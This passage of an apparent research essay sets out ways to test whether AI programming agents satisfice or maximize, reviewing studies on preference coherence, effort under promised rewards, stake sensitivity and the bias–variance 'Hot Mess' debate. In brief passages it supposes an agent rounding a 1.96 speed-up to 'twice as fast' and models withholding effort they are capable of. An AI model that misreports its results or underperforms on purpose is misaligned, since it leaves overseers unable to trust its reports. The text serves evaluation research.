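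One of the paper's examples works as an improvement test. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders, so it picked whichever option came first. With $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car. A satisficer content with either $3,000 or a car would still have taken the car over $10,000 whenever the car came first. So for this pair, GPT-4o was close to indifferent between the options rather than satisfied with either, though this is a single example chosen as an illustration.

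Forced choices can also produce preferences that disappear when the agent can give a neutral answer. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had the same model compare lives from 11 countries, presenting every pair in both orders. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison.

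The ranking on the four-point scale may therefore come from weak associations that break a tie. But training may also have taught GPT-4o to say it is neutral about human lives, whatever it would actually choose. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not repeat the original analysis exactly. The neutral answer would be more informative if the options involved different numbers of people. An agent that values all lives equally should prefer saving ten people in one country to saving one in another, and if it still claims to have no preference, it isn't comparing the lives at all.

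In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran the improvement test on 16 model configurations. They used a language model to write three worse and three better versions of each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues. They then compared all seven versions with each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, 10 in each order. If an improvement never makes an outcome less preferred, the share of comparisons a version wins should never fall as the versions get better.

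On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed. The pass rate ranged from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through the first stage of training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. The criterion is strict, because one small dip makes a sequence fail. The sequences still moved mostly in one direction, and a monotonic curve fitted them with an average R² of 0.93.

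These failures don't look like satisficing. When the models saw two versions of the same outcome side by side, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, whereas a satisficer that found both acceptable would have taken whichever came first. The failures were also reversals, in which preference for an option fell as the option improved. In an example from MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a web summary of the study, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between saving an alligator and giving a person ten minutes of happiness. As the happiness became more intense, the model's preference for it dropped at two of the six steps. Improving an option can leave a satisficer's choice unchanged, but it can't make the satisficer switch away from that option. A softmax chooser would pick the improved option less often only by chance in a small sample.

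Chance probably doesn't explain most of the reversals, since Ajayi and colleagues found that the models usually gave nearly the same answer in all 20 trials. Part of this consistency comes from using a sampling temperature of zero, which made each model always give its most likely answer, so a slight preference could look like certainty. But half of the trials reversed the order of the options, so an agent that took the first acceptable option would have split its answers evenly. It seems more likely that the models misjudged particular wordings in the same way each time, which is a bias and not random variation. Reasoning before answering helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 (the smallest model's score rose from 25.3% to 58.2%), but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

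Ajayi and colleagues also argue that random noise would have affected all topics equally, while the models did much worse on religion and personal freedom than on life and species. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, after they removed faulty items, only one of the 100 outcomes concerned religion, three concerned personal freedom and four concerned life and species.

A clear question can remove much of the variation. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic 175 short questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer, and sampled each answer 20 times. The models took the equivalent of only 1.06 incompatible positions per question. Graham and colleagues suggest that part of the inconsistency in other studies reflects indifference or ambiguous questions. Their questions may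 overstate how consistent these models are, because companies train them to answer such questions consistently. Ambiguity is easy to overlook in instructions for a programming agent. If the instruction does not say whether "fast" refers to starting the program or running it, the agent may interpret it differently from run to run, and its choices will then vary even if it makes no errors and has no aspiration level.

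In all of these experiments, the model's answer had no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which covers twenty models, avoided this problem by requiring models to carry out the tasks they chose. Some of the choices were between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. A tester of programming agents could prepare two working versions of a program, one 2.2 times as fast as the original and the other 3 times as fast, and let the agent measure both and submit one. The tester could repeat this in both orders, and then with the faster version improved, to apply the paired-choice and improvement tests to a choice the agent acts on.

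### Results that pile up just past a target

A programming agent often improves one program little by little instead of choosing from a set of options, so its stopping point is the choice that varies. If its aspiration level is a twofold speed-up and each change adds at most 0.1 to the speed-up, every run that reaches 2.0 will end between 2.0 and 2.1. Economists call this clustering of results bunching.

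An aspiration level doesn't always produce a pile of results at the target. If an agent draws offers uniformly between 0 and 100 and stops at the first one worth at least 80, its results will be spread evenly from 80 to 100, with none below 80. The tester should look for a pile only when progress comes in small steps, and otherwise for a lack of results below the target.

Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, found bunching in 9.5 million marathon finishing times. There were 92,970 finishers in the last minute before four hours and 71,682 in the minute after, a difference of 29.6%. The difference was 51.4% at three hours and 21.7% at three and a half. Without bunching, the later minute should have had more finishers in each case, since all three times are faster than the median. Few runners could win money, so prizes do not explain the pattern. Runners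 on course to finish just before a round number were also more likely to speed up over the last two kilometres and less likely to slow down.

Runners responded to the time they could see. Large races record both the time since the official start and the time since the runner crossed the starting line, which most runners' watches show. Where both were available, the excess of finishers around four hours was 13.4% by the runner's own time and 5.7% by the official clock. A pile in a programming agent's results should likewise be clearest in the speed-ups the agent measured.

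Maximizers can bunch at a target too, so bunching does not prove that an agent has stopped trying to maximize. Allen and colleagues show that runners who weigh benefits against effort perfectly will bunch if the benefit jumps at the target or grows more slowly beyond it. Suppose each additional unit of speed-up is worth 2 points up to a twofold speed-up and 1 point after that. Suppose also that the effort needed for the next unit, measured in points, is k times the speed-up already reached, where k is higher for more difficult programs. At a speed-up of 2, that effort is 2k. For every program with k between 0.5 and 1, it lies between 1 and 2 points, so a maximizer stops at exactly 2.0 on all of these programs, even though they differ considerably in difficulty.

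A habit of using round numbers can also produce a pile. An agent that measures 1.96 or 2.04 may report "twice as fast", so the tester should measure the delivered program independently. Allen and colleagues relied on electronic timing for the same reason. Language models also favour some numbers that are not round. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) examines a model that tended to answer 17 where any number would have done. To separate a habit from a response to the target, the tester can set a target such as 1.83 and check whether the pile moves there.

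Repeated measurement can make results pile up just above a round number, even when the results aren't rounded. Pope and Simonsohn, cited by Allen and colleagues, found that students who just missed a round score on a college admission test were more likely to retake it. Similarly, an agent that times its program again whenever it measures a speedup of 1.97, but stops when it measures 2.01, will report too many results just above 2.0 without making the program faster.

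A tester of software agents can run the same agent on the same programs with and without a stated target and compare the results. Allen and colleagues had no such comparison, so they fitted a smooth curve to the finishing times on either side of four hours to estimate how many runners would have finished around then if nobody had cared about the number.

If the pile appears at 2.0 even in those runs, it may come from training. Suppose the training tasks gave the same full reward for any speed-up of at least 2.0. The agent may have learned to stop when it measures 2.0, which is an aspiration level in the behavioural sense, wherever it came from. Or it may have learned to do about as much work as was usually needed to pass, a fixed effort budget. On programs like those in training, both habits put most results just past 2.0. Testing the agent on easier and harder programs can distinguish them.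 If it has learned a level, the results stay near 2.0. If it has learned an amount of work, they are higher on easier programs and lower on harder ones.

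## Raising the stakes

Higher rewards should reduce a noisy maximizer's errors but make no difference to an agent with a fixed aspiration level, so the tester can raise the rewards and check whether the results improve. If they don't, the finding is hard to interpret, because people and language models can fail to respond to higher stakes for reasons unrelated to aspiration levels.

### What the softmax rule predicts

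If the tester multiplies every reward by k, the softmax rule becomes

p_i = exp(k·v_i / T) / Σ_j exp(k·v_j / T) = exp(v_i / (T/k)) / Σ_j exp(v_j / (T/k)).

Multiplying the rewards by k is thus the same as dividing the temperature by k. For two options whose values differ by d, the rule reduces to

log(p_better / p_worse) = k·d / T,

so doubling the rewards doubles the logarithm of the odds. This is a much more specific prediction than "fewer errors", and checking it takes at least three reward levels. The table shows how often four agents take the better of two options, shown in random order, when d and T are both 1.

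| Rewards multiplied by | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 73% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Softmax, plus lapses in 10% of choices | 71% | 84% | 93% | 95% |
| Lapses in 54% of choices | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Aspiration level that both options meet | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Higher rewards don't reduce lapses, so an agent whose only errors are lapses responds to stakes no more than a satisficer does. The agent in the second row levels off at 95%, so a tester who tried only the two highest reward levels could wrongly conclude that it ignores stakes.

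The equivalence also fails if the agent misjudges the results rather than the payoffs. Suppose it measures the twofold version as 3.1 times as fast and the threefold version as 2.9 times as fast. If the reward per unit of speed is ten times as large, the agent expects 31 and 29 points and still picks the wrong version. A larger reward can help this agent only if it makes the agent measure again.

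Training can remove the effect of raising the stakes. Many training algorithms subtract the average reward from each reward in a batch and divide by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 then become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 10, 20 and 30, so an agent learns exactly the same thing from either set. A trained network's temperature also doesn't fall automatically when someone raises the rewards. Its choices can respond only if its input includes the size of the rewards and it learned to use that information during training.

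Raising the stakes requires a larger difference in reward between a good result and a better one. A bonus for any finished program cancels out of the softmax rule, just as an equal penalty on every option does.

### Higher pay and human error

Economists have often dismissed errors in laboratory experiments by arguing that people would answer correctly if enough money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. They offered some students up to $1.30 for a correct answer and others up to $130, more than the median student's monthly income.

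People often get these questions wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people answer 10 shillings for the ball, but the correct answer is 5. In another, students estimated the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, which is about 8% because the disease is rare at her age. A third asked which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Enke and colleagues used an abstract and a more intuitive version of each of the last two.

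| Task | Correct at standard pay | Change at 100 times the pay | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball type questions | 38% | +10 points | +35% |
| Rare disease, probabilities | 11% | −3 points | +47% |
| Rare disease, frequencies | 25% | +8 points | +52% |
| Card selection, abstract | 19% | −5 points | +30% |
| Card selection, everyday rule | 59% | +3 points | +28% |

Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. In another task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number. The high payment made them spend 24% longer but did not reduce the number's influence on their estimates.

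The extra time shows that the students cared about the money. If they had been softmax choosers who knew which answer was better, dividing their temperature by 100 would have removed nearly all their errors. Enke and colleagues suggest that the students often lacked the right way of looking at the problem, which is hard to find just by trying harder. Among students with the same pay, an extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Overconfidence may have contributed too. On a scale up to 7, students rated their confidence in their answers to the bat-and-ball and card questions at 6.2 on average, and someone who is sure that the ball costs 10 shillings has little reason to think further, however much a correct answer pays.

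A tester of software agents should therefore record effort as well as results. If an agent makes more attempts at higher stakes but its programs get no faster, it is responding to the stakes and something else, probably a lack of ability, is limiting its results. An unchanged result is evidence about aspiration levels only on tasks where the agent has already shown that it can do better. The test should also cover a wide range of stakes. The students spent about as long on questions with no pay as on questions with standard pay, so an experiment that stopped at $1.30 would have shown no response.

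### Promising money to language models

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI eight tasks that economists use to measure people's effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts. One prompt was neutral, one said there was no pay, and one offered $0.50 per correct answer. The other two repeated the statements about pay and also told the model it was a human participant.

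Average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% under all five prompts. With 3,680 answers per prompt, the experiment can rule out an average gain of more than about three percentage points from promising money. When promised money, individual models did better on some tasks and worse on others, with no visible pattern.

Belotti and colleagues conclude that each query sets off a fixed computation, however the prompt is worded, so the models always exert as much effort as their architecture allows and cannot adjust it. This may be roughly right for a model that answers at once. But a language model runs its network again for every token it writes, and many of the tested models write out reasoning before they answer, so a prompt that leads to longer reasoning increases the computation.

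The experiment left models little room to reason longer because of the money. Belotti and colleagues capped each response at 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, and counted anything longer as wrong. For models with adjustable reasoning, they set the effort to "high" and allowed up to 80% of the cap, about 1,640 tokens, for reasoning. A model that reasoned longer could have hit the cap and been marked wrong, so accuracy might have stayed flat even if the money affected how the models reasoned.

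The choice of tasks also limited how much the promise of money could improve accuracy. Average accuracy under the neutral prompt was already 90% or more on four of the eight tasks. On sudoku it was 25%, but inability or the token cap may have prevented improvement. The result is good evidence that a promise of $0.50 doesn't help with short puzzles under a tight limit, but weak evidence that models have no aspiration level to adjust. A better test would raise the cap to, say, 30,000 tokens and compare the number of tokens used with and without the promise.

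Belotti and colleagues also propose detecting participants who secretly rely on a language model by looking for answers that don't change with pay. The students in Nairobi would often have failed this check, since standard pay hardly changed their answers either.

Other experiments show that wording can change how much work a model does. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put short statements before a wide range of tasks and had another language model grade the answers. They tested five models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Promising $1,000 for successfully completing the task had mixed effects on effort and quality. Threatening a loss of money lengthened answers, and it raised effort and quality more than the promise did in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Calling the task meaningless reduced effort, quality and length across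 the models.

These results are evidence against a fixed amount of work, but weaker evidence about the effect of stakes. The $1,000 was for completing the task, regardless of quality, so it may have added the same value to every completed answer without increasing the reward for a better one. A statement that effort is pointless can act as an instruction that a worse answer is acceptable, which lowers the aspiration level without changing the value of a better answer. Length is also a crude measure of effort, because a longer answer may contain more padding.

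Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, varied the stakes over a much wider range. In each of 25 rounds, four models divided 100 points between two assets. The models were told that only one asset, chosen at random, would pay out. In a second version, they divided the points between themselves and another person. Wang and colleagues scored each set of choices from 0 to 1, where 1 means the choices are consistent with maximizing some utility function. They then multiplied the returns by 10, 100 and 1,000.

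If inconsistent choices were softmax errors, the scores should have risen towards 1. The scores of the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell instead, from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802 in the investment task and from 0.994 to 0.935 at the highest stakes in the sharing task. Wang and colleagues report no such decline for the other three models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored almost exactly 1 from the start, so their scores could hardly rise.

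Qwen's scores could have fallen because of the numbers themselves. Multiplying a return of 0.8 dollars by 1,000 changes the text from "0.8" to "800", and a small model may handle some numbers worse than others. To avoid this, the tester can keep the returns in points and change only the value of a point. The consistency score is also a poor measure of effort. An agent that always puts 50 points into each asset gets a perfect score without looking at the returns, because spending a fixed share of a budget on each good maximizes a standard utility function.

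### Stakes that change preferences

The stake test assumes that larger rewards change how often the agent errs but not what it prefers. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption fails for some recent models. They offered models a choice between a sure amount of money and a gamble with equal chances of paying 50% more or 50% less than its average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. For each gamble, they varied the sure amount to find where the model switched between the two options.

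Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick were nearly indifferent to risk at every level of stakes. Four frontier models became more cautious as the sums grew. At the lowest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of the gamble's average payoff to avoid the risk. At the highest, it would give up 24%, accepting about $7.6 million for certain in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The figure rose from about 5% to about 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

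Now suppose a programming agent can deliver a reliable twofold version or try a risky rewrite that might triple the speed. If higher rewards make the agent more cautious, it will settle for twofold more often, which looks like an aspiration level that the stakes have failed to overcome. The tester can separate caution from error by fitting

probability of choosing the gamble = 1 / (1 + exp((s − s*) / T)),

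where s is the sure amount and s* is the amount at which the agent is indifferent, both as percentages of the gamble's average. A change in caution moves s*. A reduction in random error lowers T, which makes the switch more abrupt but leaves it in the same place.

In another part of the study, the payoffs were game tokens, and Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that the tokens would determine one of three consequences, depending on the condition: extra computing hardware for an AI system, stronger steering of an AI system towards helpful behaviour, or money for a person. Eight of the nine models, all except GPT-5.6 Sol, changed their choices in response to at least one of these, nearly always towards the sure amount. Describing a consequence can therefore affect a model's choices even when nobody delivers it.

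Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, found a similar response in a management task. They had 21 models assign projects to an AI system or a person, given the expected accuracy of each and how much the person would enjoy the work. When the experimenters described a project as having higher stakes, every model gave more weight to accuracy relative to enjoyment. Most models changed these weights much more than people did.

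However, nine of the ten models whose reasoning the experimenters could measure used fewer reasoning tokens at high stakes than at low stakes. Collins and colleagues suggest that the models may think less about some decisions when more depends on them. A simpler possibility is that the decision became easier, because there is less to weigh up once accuracy matters far more than enjoyment. A tester who uses tokens to measure effort should therefore raise the stakes without changing which considerations matter. In a programming task where only speed counts, this means increasing the reward for speed.

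### When the promised reward is no stake at all

The main objection to nearly all of these experiments is that telling an agent about money may not give it a stake in the outcome. Belotti and colleagues paid their models nothing, and the models had no use for money anyway. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model may have no utility function of its own, only behaviour that its training produced. If so, raising the payment promised in the prompt from $0.50 to $500 may not change k in the softmax rule.

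One response is to promise outcomes that the model prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to estimate seven models' rankings of outcomes from forced choices. The outcomes included saving people of various nationalities, saving animals and adopting particular policies. The rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, supposedly for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the pairs of texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

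The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of decided comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in preference did not help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays.

Zhou and Ackerman then used the same tasks and judges to test other changes to the prompt.

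| Change to the prompt | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome in place of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Direct appeal to perform well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer in place of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause in place of no stated cause | 40.5% |

The direct appeal improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could do better and the judges could recognize better work. Zhou and Ackerman also compared texts written for preferred outcomes with texts from the ordinary prompt that had lost to direct-appeal texts. The texts written for preferred outcomes won 48.6% of the time, so the models were not at their limit when they wrote them. This is strong evidence against the claim that models have no effort to adjust.

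Agents with an aspiration level that depends on the instructions would also be expected to show this pattern. A direct appeal for better work would raise the level, while a more valuable prize would leave it unchanged. But an agent that places no value on the prize would behave in the same way, whether or not it has an aspiration level. A model might also treat the competition as fictional. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences in forced choices don't act as incentives in other settings. The models did weaker work for harmful causes, so they did not ignore the sponsor's plans altogether, although Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid supporting.

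A better remedy is to change how the task is scored. If the programming agent's job is to earn the highest score on a benchmark, the tester can change how many points each speed-up earns instead of offering money. The agent can see its score after every attempt, and raising that score is part of its task. This still assumes that the agent pursues the score, which the tester can check by changing what the score rewards. If the agent starts saving memory when low memory use earns points, it is acting on the score. If the same agent ignores a fourfold increase in the points for additional speed, its lack of response is much more informative than it would be after a promise of dollars.

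The most direct remedy is to train matched agents under different reward scales. They should start from the same network and train on the same tasks in the same order, with the rewards multiplied by 1, 2 or 4 and no rescaling. Training for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy gives each result a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(k × reward / β), where π₀ is the result's probability under the starting model. For two results whose rewards differ by d,

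log(p_better / p_worse) = log(π₀_better / π₀_worse) + k·d / β.

The first term on the right is habit and the second is the response to reward. Suppose the starting model delivers the twofold version nine times as often as the threefold one, and d and β are both 1. After ideal training, the agent would choose the threefold version over the twofold one 23% of the time at the original rewards, 45% with doubled rewards and 86% with quadrupled rewards. Its choices at the two higher scales show that it isn't satisfied with twofold, although it appears to be at the original scale.

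In practice, training stops before the agent reaches the best policy, and with some algorithms larger rewards produce larger updates to the network. An agent trained on quadrupled rewards may simply have learned more in the same number of steps, so the tester should compare the agents after their results have levelled off. Training several agents is also expensive, and someone testing a commercial model usually cannot retrain it, so changing the score is often the only practical option.

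### Changing one thing at a time

Multiplying every payoff leaves it unclear whether the agent's aspiration level applies to the result or to the payoff. Raising only the rewards above the supposed level avoids this problem. For example, suppose a searcher draws offers between 0 and 100, loses 2 points per draw and stops at 80. The tester changes the rewards so that each unit above 80 earns four points instead of one, and leaves the rest unchanged. An offer of 80 still earns 80 points, so an agent with an aspiration level of 80 should stop there whether the level applies to offers or to points. A maximizer's stopping value rises to 90, just as it does when all payoffs are four times as high, because it depends only on the rewards for offers above it.

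Two further changes separate the remaining explanations. The tester first raises the stated target from 80 to 90 without changing the payoffs, then restores the original target and raises the cost of a draw from 2 to 8. The table gives the stopping value for each agent.

| Agent | Original conditions | Higher reward above 80 | Stated target of 90 | Cost of 8 per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration level taken from the stated target | 80 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
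| Aspiration level of its own | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Priced stopping | 80 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Priced stopping, with a cap of 80 on utility | 72 | 72 | 72 | 55 |

The reward test is not enough, as the last row shows. Like a satisficer, an agent whose utility stops rising at 80 ignores the extra reward, but it accepts worse options when the penalty for searching rises. A noisy maximizer choosing among finished programs responds only to the extra reward. With the three program versions used earlier and a temperature of 1, awarding five points instead of one for the step from twofold to threefold raises the share of threefold results from 67% to 99%.

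An agent responds to none of the changes if it has its own aspiration level, has a fixed effort budget, or has reached its capability ceiling. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to return to the search records and the capability tests. Some search agents ignored a stated price for each call, so it helps to subtract that price from the same score that rewards speed.

Announcing a higher reward above 80 can itself raise an aspiration level, just as a request to continue can. To control for this, the tester can send two versions of the message that differ only in the reward, which is 1.1 points per unit above 80 in one and 4 in the other. A satisficer that responds only to the announcement should change its stopping value by the same amount in both. A maximizer should stop at about 81 in the first version and 90 in the second.

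The experiment needs few runs if the tester records the offers the agent turns down. Under the higher reward, an offer between 80 and 90 separates the two main accounts, because the satisficer accepts it and the maximizer rejects it. The first offer of at least 80 falls in that range half the time, so 40 runs should give about 20 such decisions. Even if both agents make the wrong choice one time in five, the satisficer will accept about 16 of the 20 offers and the maximizer about four.

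## Comparing models of different size and thinking time

A tester can also vary the agent's ability, rather than the value of a result, by running the same tasks on a larger model or giving the same model longer to think. As ability increases, the gap between the agent's result and the best it could achieve should shrink if errors cause the gap, but grow if the agent has a fixed aspiration level, because the best achievable result improves while the agent still stops at the same level.

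### Three ways a shortfall can change

Suppose a tester measures the capability ceilings of three models of increasing size on the same tasks and gets 70, 85 and 95 points. The table shows three patterns the models' actual results could follow, with the shortfall from the ceiling in brackets.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | 70 | 85 | 95 |
| Fixed level | 65 (5) | 65 (20) | 65 (30) |
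| Shrinking gap | 56 (14) | 76.5 (8.5) | 91.2 (3.8) |
| Fixed fraction | 56 (14) | 68 (17) | 76 (19) |

**Fixed level.** An aspiration level of 65 produces this pattern if the agents improve their work in small steps and so end just past the level. The averages differ if each attempt is an independent draw, equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and the model's ceiling. The three models then accept their first result of at least 65 and average 67.5, 75 and 80. A tester who saw only these averages might reject a fixed level, although no model ever accepted less than 65. Weaker models help to confirm the pattern, because results should follow the ceiling up to 65 and then stay flat. A model with a ceiling of 50, for example, can deliver at most 50. The same pattern would also appear if the agent were a maximizer whose utility stops rising at 65, or if the test could not award more than 65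 points.

A **shrinking gap** between score and ceiling is what one would expect if larger models make fewer errors, but it does not follow from the softmax rule alone. With many options spread evenly between 0 and the ceiling, a softmax chooser scores below the ceiling by roughly its temperature, wherever the ceiling is. At a temperature of 14, the three models would score about 56, 71 and 81. To produce the shrinking gap, the temperature has to fall from about 15 in the small model to about 4 in the large one. That is plausible if larger models judge their options better, which the tester can check by asking each model to estimate the value of some options separately.

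**Fixed fraction.** All three models reach 80% of their ceilings, and at least three explanations predict a roughly constant fraction. With independent draws, an agent that always makes four attempts and keeps the best averages exactly 80% of its ceiling. An agent that takes the first result worth at least 60% of its ceiling, an aspiration level that rises with ability, also averages 80%. A maximizer that loses 2 points per attempt averages 62, 76 and 85, or 88%, 89% and 90% of the ceiling, and few experiments are precise enough to distinguish that from a constant fraction.

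To separate these explanations, the tester has to return to the search records and vary the charge per attempt. The agent with a fixed effort budget makes four attempts in every run, while the other two sometimes stop after one and sometimes need ten. Raising the charge from 2 to 8 doubles the maximizer's average shortfall (from 9 to 18 points for the medium model) but does not affect the other two agents.

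Identifying any of the three patterns also requires accurate ceiling estimates. If the tester underestimates the large model's ceiling as 80, its score of 76 appears to be 95% of the ceiling, and the tester can mistake a fixed fraction for a shrinking gap.

### Splitting the error into bias and variance

An average can't show whether a model misses in the same way every time or in a different way on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this for models of different sizes and for reasoning of different lengths. They ran each model at least 30 times on every question and split its error into two parts:

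error = bias² + variance.

For a numerical result, the error is the average squared distance from the best possible result. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the best one, and variance is the spread of the results around their own average. They then defined

error-incoherence = Σ variance(q) / Σ error(q),

where the sums run over all the questions q. A value of 0 means that the model fails identically every time, and 1 means that all of its error is scatter.

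The tasks included two multiple-choice question sets (GPQA, on graduate-level science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in real software and unit tests check their fixes. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all now old. Further comparisons used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. Harder questions take longer, so the experimenters also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was about the same. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, slightly lowering error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

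The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest group error-incoherence stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. These networks always output their most likely next symbol, so each would repeat its path exactly from the same starting point. The measured variance came from comparing 4,096 different starting points, so it is poor evidence about random error.

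### Measuring the same data again

Graham and colleagues found that the ratio gives strange results on multiple-choice questions. The central tendency is the model's most common answer, so when that answer is correct, the bias is zero and every wrong answer counts as variance. They ran the original code on invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question.

| How the nine answers were distributed | Error-incoherence |
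|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four correct, three for one wrong option and two for the other | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.940 |
| One correct, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times in nine gets the maximum score for incoherence, higher than a model that answers at random.

Over a set of questions, the ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to each question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time on 50 of them and is right eight times in ten on the rest. It therefore has 100 deviations and 600 wrong answers, a ratio of 0.17. A larger model repeats the same wrong answer on only 5 questions and is right nine times in ten on the other 95, so it has 95 deviations and 145 wrong answers.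 Its ratio is 0.66, almost four times as high, although it deviates slightly less often.

The measure for code has a similar property. If a program passes a unit test in a share p of runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to error is p. An agent that passes the test 90% of the time scores 0.9 and one that passes it 10% of the time scores 0.1, even though the variance is 0.09 for both.

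Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original answers from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3:

- the entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are spread over more options
- how often two attempts at the same question disagree
- how often an attempt differs from the model's most common answer
- how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

On both the hardest fifth of MMLU and GPQA, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. These results contradict the claim that larger models fail more haphazardly on hard questions. Larger models' answers vary less, but the ratio can still rise because their consistent errors fall faster than the variation does.

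The finding about reasoning length is more reliable. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about for longer, so the number of wrong answers grows. If the ratio also grows, the number of deviations must be growing faster than the number of wrong answers. The flaw in the ratio cannot produce this result, at least on multiple-choice questions.

Longer reasoning may not be causing the scatter. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions may be responsible, since a long chain of argument can plausibly justify more of the options than a short one. A model may also write more because it is struggling. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared six reasoning models with people on three kinds of problem. On the same visual puzzle, models that failed had generally written more than models that succeeded, while people who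 failed had generally spent less time. The pattern was similar for intuitive reasoning but less clear for relational reasoning. Each model attempted each problem only once, so the study compares different models, not runs of one model. The result is still a reason to assign the amount of thinking at random instead of sorting finished runs by length.

### Why neither part identifies an aspiration level

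Bias and variance may not reliably distinguish an aspiration level from random error. The next table shows both for agents choosing among the three program versions used earlier, where the best possible result is 3.

| Agent | Average speed-up | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration level of 2, same search order every time | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximizer that always misjudges this program | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
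| Aspiration level of 2, takes either faster version equally often | 2.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 2.58 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 2.85 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.88 |

The first two agents have identical scores but stop at a twofold speed-up for different reasons. The first and third have the same aspiration level and differ only in search order. The softmax agents have some bias because no version exceeds a threefold speed-up, so every error lowers the average. Halving the temperature removes most of the error but raises error-incoherence from 0.70 to 0.88.

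*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes a related objection, that bias from lack of ability differs from bias from lack of inclination. A model too weak to find the threefold version would score the same as the first two agents. In a reply to that critique, one of the "Hot Mess" researchers proposed the more modest name "cross-sample error-consistency" for what they had measured.

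Multiple-choice questions are also poorly suited to testing for satisficing, because they rarely offer an option that is worse than the best answer but still acceptable. An agent could still have an aspiration level for its own confidence and stop reasoning once it is, say, 80% sure. To detect that, the tester would need to ask for the agent's confidence during its reasoning and check whether the probability of stopping jumps at some confidence level.

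### The amortization test

The amortization test gives the same network more computation at run time, either by letting it reason before it acts or by adding a planner that tries several actions and compares them. If the shortfall is an amortization gap, meaning that it came from answering too quickly, it should disappear.

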